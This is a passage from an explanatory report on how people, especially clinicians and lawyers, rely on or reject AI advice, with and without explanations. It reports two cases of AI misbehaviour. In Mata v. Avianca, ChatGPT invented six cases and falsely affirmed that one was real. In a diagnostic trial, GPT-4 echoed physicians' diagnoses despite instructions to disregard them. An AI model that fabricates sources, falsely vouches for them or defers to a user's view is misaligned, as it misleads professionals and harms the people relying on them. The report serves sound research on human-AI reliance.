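Guo and colleagues define three quantities that researchers can estimate to test whether an explanation could help and whether it does. In the table, R(∅) is the best expected utility for someone who knows only how common each state is. A stands for the decisions people make without the explanation, and R(A) is the best expected utility for an ideal reasoner who sees only those decisions.

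| Value | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | R(X) − R(∅) | The most that anyone could gain by using the data on each case |
| Human-complementary | R(X) − R(A) | The part of that gain that people's own decisions do not already capture |
| Behavioural | Average utility with the explanation − average utility without it | The effect on real users in a randomised experiment |

The first two values do not depend on which explanation the software provides, and they limit how much any explanation could achieve by helping people use the data better. To assess a particular explanation, researchers can calculate how well the ideal reasoner would do with that explanation alone, or with the explanation and people's decisions.

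Guo and colleagues illustrate this with chest X-rays from a hospital database. The decision is whether to perform an invasive procedure on a patient who may have heart dysfunction. The researchers inferred from blood tests which patients had it. The procedure scores 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not, and doing nothing always scores 0.5. An ideal reasoner who used the patients' data would score about 0.12 higher than one who knew only how common the condition was, an improvement of roughly a quarter.

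Explanations using LIME, SHAP or similar past cases provided little of this potential gain themselves. The researchers also estimated radiologists' decisions by applying a set of rules to their written reports. The human-complementary value was again about 0.12, so these decisions captured almost none of the available gain, and adding an explanation to them helped little. An overlay could still be useful if it led a radiologist to notice something in the image, but the example didn't test this because no radiologist used the explanations. The simulated decisions are also a crude substitute for real ones, which might leave less room for improvement.

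The researchers then applied the method to two published experiments. In one, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, leaving plenty of room to improve. Highlighting the words that most influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. Most of the explanations added almost nothing to what people's own decisions already captured, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

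The hotel experiment also tested highlighting words at random, which raised accuracy by 7 points. Random highlights are unrelated to the reasons for the advice, so they cannot have helped people judge it. They may have made people read more carefully or follow the AI more often. Much of the benefit of the genuine highlights could have come from the same effects.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues propose an account of over-reliance that explains why people might ignore even a useful explanation. A user can either rely on the AI or engage with the task, by solving it or checking the AI's answer. Engaging takes effort but improves the chance of being right. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes engaging much easier.

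Similarly, under the earlier rule for when a check is worth the effort, a good explanation makes checking easier or more likely to catch an error. The maze-solvers accepted fewer wrong answers when they received 50 cents for each correct answer instead of 1 cent. If the AI is wrong on a fifth of the mazes, a check that catches every error is worth 10 cents per maze with the larger bonus and a fifth of a cent with the smaller one.

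The five maze studies had 731 participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI named one. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall. On 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On 50 × 50 mazes, which were much harder to solve unaided, it reduced this over-reliance.

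The format of the explanation also affected over-reliance. When the researchers gave the path as a written list of directions, such as "left, up, right", people accepted wrong answers about as often as they did with no explanation. When the highlighted path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People were also willing to give up more pay for an explanation when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read. Over-reliance in these experiments therefore varied with the effort and reward involved.

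However, the researchers simulated the AI and designed its explanations to contain a visible mistake whenever its answer was wrong. When software labels a malignant lesion benign, its overlay may look just like the overlay on a harmless lesion. Making the overlay easier to read would reduce the effort of checking it, but would not make the check any better at catching errors.

The account also suggests why explanations failed in some earlier studies. Following a written argument about a difficult passage can be as hard as working through the passage itself, so the explanation saves the reader no effort.

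### Explanations that let a user verify the answer

Fok and Weld argue more generally that explanations lead to complementary performance only to the extent that they let the user verify the AI's answer. They compare such explanations to solutions to some mathematical problems, which are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it may take an enormous search to find a way to colour a large network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each connection once.

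When people can easily check an AI's answers, even a poor AI can help. In an example from Fok and Weld, a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they accept those answers and solve the rest themselves. Their expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, slightly higher than the 0.80 they would get alone.

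In support of the claim, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier papers. In 21 of them, the explanation did not allow verification, and the person and the AI did not achieve complementary performance, which means that together they did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In another three, they achieved it without verifiable explanations, but people in those experiments did so with only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five, the explanations allowed verification and complementary performance was achieved. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and they might have classified some differently otherwise.

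Explanations also differ in how much they let a user verify. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path that goes through a wall does not prove that there is none. A path to one exit proves very little about which of three exits is nearest, and Fok and Weld predict that users would need to see the shortest path to all three. Similarly, a lawyer checking a brief can confirm from the text of a judgment that a precedent supports the point, but not that no later court has overruled it.

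For some questions, no explanation can verify the answer. For example, whether a defendant will offend again depends partly on events that have not happened yet. An explanation that cites the defendant's age and record can support an estimate of the risk, but it cannot establish whether the defendant will reoffend.

Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can be useful without verifying anything, because it can help people make better use of other information. In the earlier invented example, the AI was usually wrong when it disagreed with the person about a blurred image. An explanation that drew attention to the blur would not prove any particular answer wrong, but it could lead the person to keep their own answer when the image is blurred and follow the AI in other disagreements.

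This objection refutes the claim that only verification can help. Fok and Weld partly accept it. They say that an explanation can reveal a serious flaw, such as a lung cancer classifier's reliance on something outside the lung, but they think such obvious flaws are rare. The two sides also define success differently. Fok and Weld count the hotel review experiment as a failure because people and the AI together did not outperform the AI alone, while Guo and colleagues count the improvement over people without explanations. That improvement could be valuable to a hospital that must keep a physician in charge, even if the software alone would do better.

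### Results across many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 effect sizes, which Guo and colleagues mistakenly describe as 370 studies.

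The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

An average close to zero can result from large effects in opposite directions, and the results varied greatly between experiments. The analysis also compared experiments that differed in many ways besides whether they used explanations. The analysis is good evidence against expecting explanations to help in general, but weak evidence about any particular kind of explanation.

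The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. The combination outperformed both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own answer. They cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. When the task was to identify birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When it was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. If this interpretation is correct, the people who most need an AI's help may be the least able to judge its reasons.

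Most of these experiments predate the widespread use of LLMs. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments with generative AI, collecting 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The pattern was similar. People with AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53, but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35.

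This time, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory because the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. People could also have improved by following an accurate AI more often, without getting better at recognising its errors.

Another possible reason for the mixed results is that participants rarely found out whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers from the 2024 study and found that only 10 included conditions with such feedback. When people received explanations but no feedback, their performance with the AI was 0.31 below that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When they received both, it was 0.30 above, but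 this estimate came from only 24 effect sizes and was too imprecise to rule out no gain.

None of the experiments randomly varied feedback, so feedback may not have caused the difference. It is still a plausible cause, because people who see outcomes can learn which explanations tend to accompany errors. Physicians may never get such feedback on the lesions they leave alone.

### The law school admission questions

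Written reasons did help people recognise errors in another experiment by Cohen and colleagues. They gave 80 university students ten difficult LSAT logic questions, chosen so that ChatGPT-5 was right on six and wrong on four. All the students saw ChatGPT-5's answers. One group of 20 saw nothing else, a second group also saw its written reasons, a third also saw reasons written by people, and a fourth also saw the probability that ChatGPT-5 gave to each option.

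| What students saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Chose the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Reasons written by people | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT-5's reasons raised students' accuracy by 24 points. About two-thirds of that gain came from students accepting more right answers, and the other third came from correcting more wrong ones. The reasons therefore reduced both under-reliance and over-reliance, but under-reliance more. They did more than make the answers persuasive, because persuasion alone would have led students to correct fewer errors.

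The students who saw these reasons also outperformed ChatGPT-5, which answered 60% of the questions correctly. But no group answered without AI, so the experiment cannot establish that students and AI together do better than either alone. Even with the reasons, students failed to find the right answer more than half the time when the AI was wrong.

The evidence on error correction is also weaker than the percentages suggest. Each group had 80 chances to correct an AI error. The students who saw ChatGPT-5's reasons succeeded 38 times, and the other group succeeded 22 times. The paper reports the same test statistics for accuracy and error correction, so one set is probably a misprint.

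### Why results differ across tasks

An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student who reads that an option contradicts the passage can check the passage. The missing-panel puzzles also contain everything needed, but written reasons did not have the same benefit for them. In a separate experiment with 100 students, Cohen and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy between students who saw only the AI's answer and those who also saw written reasons, a heatmap or probabilities. Students with written reasons corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group with AI support, though this could have been due to chance.

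Cohen and colleagues suggest that students had to translate the written explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes and positions, whereas LSAT questions and their explanations are both in words. Physicians might have similar trouble with a written description of a scan. But the two experiments also used different models, and the one that explained the puzzles sometimes had difficulty counting shapes, so the type of task may not have been the main cause of the difference in results.

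The wording and content of an explanation can matter as much as the task. Students saw the same LSAT questions and the same AI answers, but those who also saw ChatGPT-5's reasons were 17 percentage points more accurate than those who saw reasons written by people. The human-written reasons came from an earlier LSAT experiment in which explanations had not helped.

One possible explanation is that the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about every answer option, including how it related to the argument. Students could then compare the case for each option instead of reading only a defence of the chosen one. The experiment did not test this feature separately, so the explanation may instead be that ChatGPT-5's reasons were clearer.

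How much an explanation can add also depends on what a person already knows. Most people can tell whether a product review is positive without help, but they are poor at detecting fake hotel reviews. Guo and colleagues recommend first testing people without explanations, then choosing the explanation that adds the most information beyond what their decisions already reflect. An explanation that helps a junior doctor might add nothing for a specialist who has already noticed everything in it.

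## What happens when clinicians use AI advice

Many of the experiments described so far tested students or paid volunteers on puzzles, reviews and exam questions. Clinicians know more about their own work, so they might judge AI advice better or dismiss it too readily. Studies have found that clinicians accept some wrong advice and reject a good deal of correct advice.

### Citations in a dermatology study

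Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested an LLM that searches medical guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it uses. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries, all working in dermatology, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the system's answer and its cited passages. They marked whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed their own answer.

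Over the 736 decisions, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the system. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 did better with the system and only one did worse.

Whether physicians followed the system depended heavily on what they thought of its citations. The table uses RAIR and RSR, the two reliance measures defined earlier.

| | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support the AI |
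|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician first right, AI wrong: kept own answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The system was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 65.8% of the others, so apparent support was a useful clue overall. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to answer the question.

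The second row of the table covers only 48 decisions, so its percentages are imprecise. The researchers also did not vary the citations, and physicians rated them after seeing the system's answer. A physician who found the answer convincing may have then read the citation more generously, in which case the citation did not cause the change of mind. No group saw the answer without citations or reconsidered the question without help, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from the citations, or even from the AI.

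The system ran on Llama-4 Scout, an older model that a hospital can run on its own computers. The researchers also used only questions for which the search had found enough material, less than half of the original set. A stronger model would make fewer errors, but physicians might catch a smaller share of them if the wrong answers came with more convincing citations.

### Wrong advice about images

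Earlier research had shown that wrong advice can mislead even specialists. In a 2023 experiment that Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

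| Radiologists' experience | Right ratings when the suggestion was right | Right ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI product did not exist, and the readings had no consequences for patients. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use. The experiment is good evidence that experienced radiologists can follow wrong advice, but it doesn't reliably show how often they do so at work. Wrong advice from people may have the same effect. Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to AI.

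Experience protected clinicians more in two smaller studies. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Junior residents recommended the right management in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound and 45.3% when it was misleading. Senior residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, did so in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases. In the malignant cases, junior residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48% when the estimate was misleading.

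The misleading estimates in that study differed from the sound ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. A senior resident may easily see that a lesion described as highly suspicious does not have a low risk of cancer. But the right decision about a biopsy can depend on whether the risk is 1% or 3%, and experience may protect physicians much less against an error that small.

In the second study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). On scans where the AI marked a false aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated them as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

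Clinicians also make omission errors. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cases where the AI had missed a cancer, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This is a large fall, although the sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors.

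In a randomised vignette study from 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians recommendations from systematically biased AI models. The biased advice made their diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect, according to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI Consilium*.

Explanations may also add little when the advice is mostly right. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant.

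### Language models in randomised trials

A language model's advice is usually harder to check than a mark on an image, because the physician may have to work through the whole diagnosis again. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using conventional resources, with or without GPT-4. Sánchez gives median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. The plausible range for GPT-4's effect was from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8, so the trial ruled out a large benefit but not a modest one.

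In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases but gave GPT-4 detailed instructions on how to work with a physician. GPT-4 assessed each case, compared its assessment with the physician's, and criticised the diagnoses in both assessments. One group of the trial's 70 physicians saw GPT-4's assessment before giving their own, and the other saw it afterwards.

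Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's assessment before answering and 82% when they saw it after giving initial answers. Those initial answers, made using conventional resources alone, scored 75%. Some of the second group's improvement may have come from looking at the case again. After this group saw the AI's assessment, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment, rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

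Whether the physician or the AI went first also affected the AI's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases where the physician went first, but in only 3% of cases where the AI went first. This happened even though GPT-4 had been instructed to disregard the physician's answer. A physician who wants an independent second opinion should therefore give the model the facts of the case without the suspected diagnosis.

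Everett and colleagues attribute their better results to the collaborative design. However, physicians were not randomly assigned between this trial and the earlier one, and the two groups differed. Only 8% of physicians in the newer trial had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier one.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues planted errors in the AI's advice, unlike the researchers in the two trials above. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained serious errors.

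Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given altered advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points across all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The physicians knew that LLMs make mistakes and could ignore the advice, but these safeguards were not enough to prevent the loss. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

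In each of these trials, physicians read a finished case description. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Madrid instead questioned simulated patients aloud. They carried out 260 consultations based on 40 difficult cases. An AI assistant listened to 140 of these consultations, chosen at random, and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. The doctors' final three diagnoses included the right one in an estimated 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

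The researchers also ran the assistant in consultations where doctors could not see it, to measure how often doctors would have made the same mistake anyway. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%), compared with 19 of 47 (40.4%) when they could not. Many of the cases where doctors seem to have accepted wrong advice may therefore be hard cases where they would have made the same mistake on their own. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, but the plausible range was from about 3 points fewer matches to 37 points more, so the study does not establish that the assistant caused any over-reliance.

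The assistant seemed to help most on the hardest cases, raising accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter and lowering it by 8 points in the easiest. This pattern is probably exaggerated, because the researchers judged difficulty by how often doctors without the assistant got a case wrong, and some cases would have seemed hard or easy by chance. The comparison also favoured the assistant because doctors without it could not look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

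### Results in working clinics

The best evidence of benefit comes from breast screening. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that screening detected cancer in 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 per 1,000 without it, while the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

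Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, including interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. If radiologists had begun to overlook many more of the cancers that the AI missed, as the readers in the eye-tracking study did, interval cancers should have become more common. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The plausible range ran from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, so the trial rules out a large increase but not a small one.

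The trial compared two ways of running a screening programme and did not measure how often radiologists accepted AI errors. They could have accepted many, with the AI's correct findings more than making up for them. The trial also did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused illness) or deaths from breast cancer. Detection rose by 1.4 per 1,000, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so it is unclear how much the women benefited from the additional diagnoses.

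Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked directly for signs that doctors copied an AI. Their trial involved 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot before their appointment, and the specialist received a report from it with a medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot by themselves and 4.4 minutes for those who had not used it.

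The researchers then trained a classifier on the specialists' notes to identify which patients had used the chatbot. It did little better than chance, and the diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly between the groups. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's output.

The evidence is weaker than that because a specialist who copies a correct diagnosis may write the same note as one who reaches it independently. The chatbot's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's in about two-thirds of cases, and most of the rest had no diagnosis in the notes to compare. Clear disagreement was rare, which could mean that the chatbot was usually right about common conditions or that specialists seldom questioned it. To tell which, researchers would need to know what specialists did when the chatbot was wrong, but the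 comparison of notes did not separate those cases.

### When clinicians reject good advice

In the dermatology study, physicians missed more correct answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. The published counts let us divide their 128 final mistakes into four groups.

| What happened | Final mistakes |
|---|---|
| The AI was right, but the physician did not switch from a wrong answer | 61 |
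| The AI was wrong, and so was the physician from the start | 44 |
| The AI was wrong, and the physician gave up a right answer | 17 |
| The AI was right, but the physician gave up a right answer | 6 |

In 219 decisions, either the physician's first answer or the AI's answer was right, but not both. The AI was right in 171 of these, while physicians' final answers were right in 141, so physicians would have done better by always switching to the AI's answer. This was true even when they saw no support in the citations, as the AI was right in 50 of those 75 decisions. By the rational standard of Guo and colleagues, these physicians relied too little on the AI, although citations also misled some of them into giving up right answers.

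The physicians had little chance to discover this, because nobody told them whether the AI's answers were right. The calculation also weights all mistakes equally, which is reasonable for exam questions but not for patient care.

The randomised trials of language models had similar results. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, far higher than the physicians who could consult it. The researchers suggested that physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial did not test these explanations. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored 87% to 90%, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. This was slightly higher than both groups of physicians, but the difference was not statistically significant.

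Some physicians conclude that a doctor's supervision of AI could make care worse. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA argues that when AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it also outperforms humans working with AI. This fits the average result Vaccaro and colleagues found across many kinds of task. The models in these medical trials are well behind the best current ones, so the AI's lead on written cases has probably grown.

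Written cases give the AI an advantage, however, because someone has already questioned and examined the patient, chosen the relevant findings and written them down. In the Madrid simulation, the assistant had to rely on what the doctor asked, and its accuracy was not clearly different from that of doctors working with or without it. The simulation included only 260 consultations, so it could have missed a real difference. The result still suggests that an AI's score on written cases is a poor guide to how it would perform if it had to gather the information itself.

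Radiologists call the tendency to reject useful automated advice "algorithmic aversion". *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes it as the opposite of automation bias. Experience might increase it. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the senior residents in their study had re-examined the cases carefully or had dismissed estimates that contradicted their first impression. Dismissing such estimates out of habit would look like good judgement in any test where the contradictory advice is always wrong.

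Rejecting advice can also be right when a system performs poorly. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez reports that an evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who gave little weight to those alerts was not necessarily under-relying on the model. But doctors could hardly have measured its accuracy themselves, because each saw only a few alerts at a time.

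### Loss of skill

AI can also affect how clinicians perform when they work without it. In colonoscopy, AI marks possible polyps on the live video. Some polyps are adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer, and researchers judge performance by the adenoma detection rate, the proportion of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which AI raised this rate, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

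In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using AI for some examinations. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors they had measured.

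This could mean that the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas. Sánchez points out that the study was not randomised and that the two periods could have differed in their patients, season or other trends. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss lasts. Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but looked less carefully because they had grown used to a system that alerted them. They might then recover quickly if they worked without AI for a while, whereas doctors who had lost the skill would need retraining.

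AI could still be beneficial overall even if the loss were lasting. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by 9 to 14 percentage points when doctors use it, as in the two trials, and lowers it by 6 points when they do not, as the Polish study suggests. A clinic would then find more adenomas overall if it used AI in more than about 30% to 40% of examinations. This estimate is crude because it combines results from different countries, but it shows that the overall effect depends on how often doctors have to work without AI. The loss would fall on the patients examined without it, and would matter most if the system failed for a long period.

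Sánchez's search found no other study that directly measured clinicians' unaided performance after they had used AI, so nobody knows whether the same thing happens in radiology, dermatology or general diagnosis. Trainees could be affected differently from the experienced doctors in Poland, because someone who learns with AI from the start may never acquire the skill.

### What planted errors can show about practice

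Researchers plant errors because real ones are too rare to study efficiently. If a system is wrong on 2% of cases, a physician would have to read 1,000 cases to see about 20 errors. Planting errors also lets researchers show the same case with right advice to some clinicians and wrong advice to others, as in the study of radiology residents. If the two groups then make different decisions, that is good evidence that the advice caused the difference. Most of the evidence that wrong advice can harm clinicians' decisions comes from studies of this kind.

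These studies cannot show how often clinicians make such mistakes in practice, because the researchers choose how often the AI is wrong. In the main part of the Dratsch experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and the inexperienced radiologists' scores imply an overall accuracy of about 62%. If only 5% of the suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had responded in the same way, their accuracy would have been about 77%. Neither figure shows whether the suggestions helped, because that depends on how well the same radiologists would have done without them.

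Clinicians might also respond differently in an experiment than they would at work. Those who see many errors may become suspicious, so an experiment with frequent errors could underestimate how readily they would accept a rare one. But participants know that no patient will suffer, so they may make less effort. They also usually cannot examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, all of which can catch an error. Interruptions and fatigue in real clinics, however, make errors harder to catch. The rate at which clinicians accept wrong advice in an experiment could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in practice.

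Planted errors may also differ from the errors AI systems make in practice. A researcher can put a wrong diagnosis on an easy case, where a careful physician would notice it. Real systems may tend to fail on cases that are also hard for physicians, and many cases in the Madrid simulation seem to have been hard in this way. The dermatology study avoided this problem by using the system's own mistakes, but it then had only 48 decisions in which a physician was right and the AI was wrong.

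Some evidence comes from real patients. In the Swedish ECG study, physicians accepted 47% of the software's wrong diagnoses for which their own reading was available. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease medicine, cites another study of ECG software in which clinicians accepted about a quarter of false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. Both studies concern older software that gives no reasons, so they are weak evidence of what physicians do when an LLM gives them a persuasive explanation.

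Legal claims show that AI errors may have begun to harm patients, but they don't show how often. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. A claim does not prove that AI caused the injury, and patients may never learn that a doctor used AI.

Studies that measure only whether clinicians accept advice can miss other effects on care. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers focus too much on trust, reliance and performance on the AI's task, and often don't find out when AI is useful to clinicians. An accurate risk score has little value if it arrives after the physician has decided on a biopsy. A wrong suggestion could help if it prompts the physician to ask a question that leads to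 the right diagnosis. An experiment that shows clinicians a finished case and records a single answer would miss both effects.

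## What happens when lawyers and judges use AI

A biopsy can show whether a physician was right to suspect a lesion, but most legal questions have no such test. Two competent lawyers can read the same precedents and disagree about what they mean, and an appeal court can later overrule the judge who chose between them. Researchers can count how often an AI system invents a case, but measuring how often its legal arguments are wrong is much harder.

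Legal work also has a safeguard that diagnosis lacks, because an opposing lawyer has good reason to look for mistakes. This safeguard works better for some mistakes than others. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists four kinds of AI error and what catches each. The table's last column adds whether an opponent would have a motive to point out the error.

| Error | What catches it | Would an opponent point it out? |
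|---|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | A free lookup | Yes |
| The case is real but does not support the point | A careful reading of the case | Yes, after reading it |
| A court has overturned the case or set it aside | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a case | Yes |
| The brief concedes a point needlessly or drops a good argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | No, because the opponent benefits |

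The free lookup that Hicks describes can check a citation against more than 18 million others, but it cannot show whether the case supports the point. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that for a legal claim to be reliable, the cited authority must exist and must support the claim in the right jurisdiction, at the right date and at the right stage of the proceedings.

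Many cases go unopposed. Only 6% of defendants respond to debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). When a defendant doesn't respond, only the court is likely to notice a mistake in the creditor's papers.

### Mata v. Avianca

The brief mentioned at the start of this report, which cited six non-existent cases, was filed in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Avianca argued that the passenger had sued too late. One of the passenger's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for precedents, and a colleague signed the brief without checking them. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, it said yes.

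Avianca's lawyers then told the court they could not find the cases. When the judge ordered copies, the passenger's lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had generated. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He found bad faith in "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court", according to the order as quoted by Vaquill, a legal data company.

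This case shows all three links from output to harm. ChatGPT invented the cases, the lawyers accepted them, and the filing had consequences. Because Avianca's lawyers looked up the citations, those consequences were mainly the penalty and the time that they and the court lost. The judge also dismissed the passenger's claim as too late, so the invented cases did not change the result. If nobody had noticed them, they might have helped the passenger and harmed Avianca. An AI error that a lawyer accepts can therefore harm the other side, whereas one that a physician accepts usually harms the physician's own patient.

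### Counting the cases that courts notice

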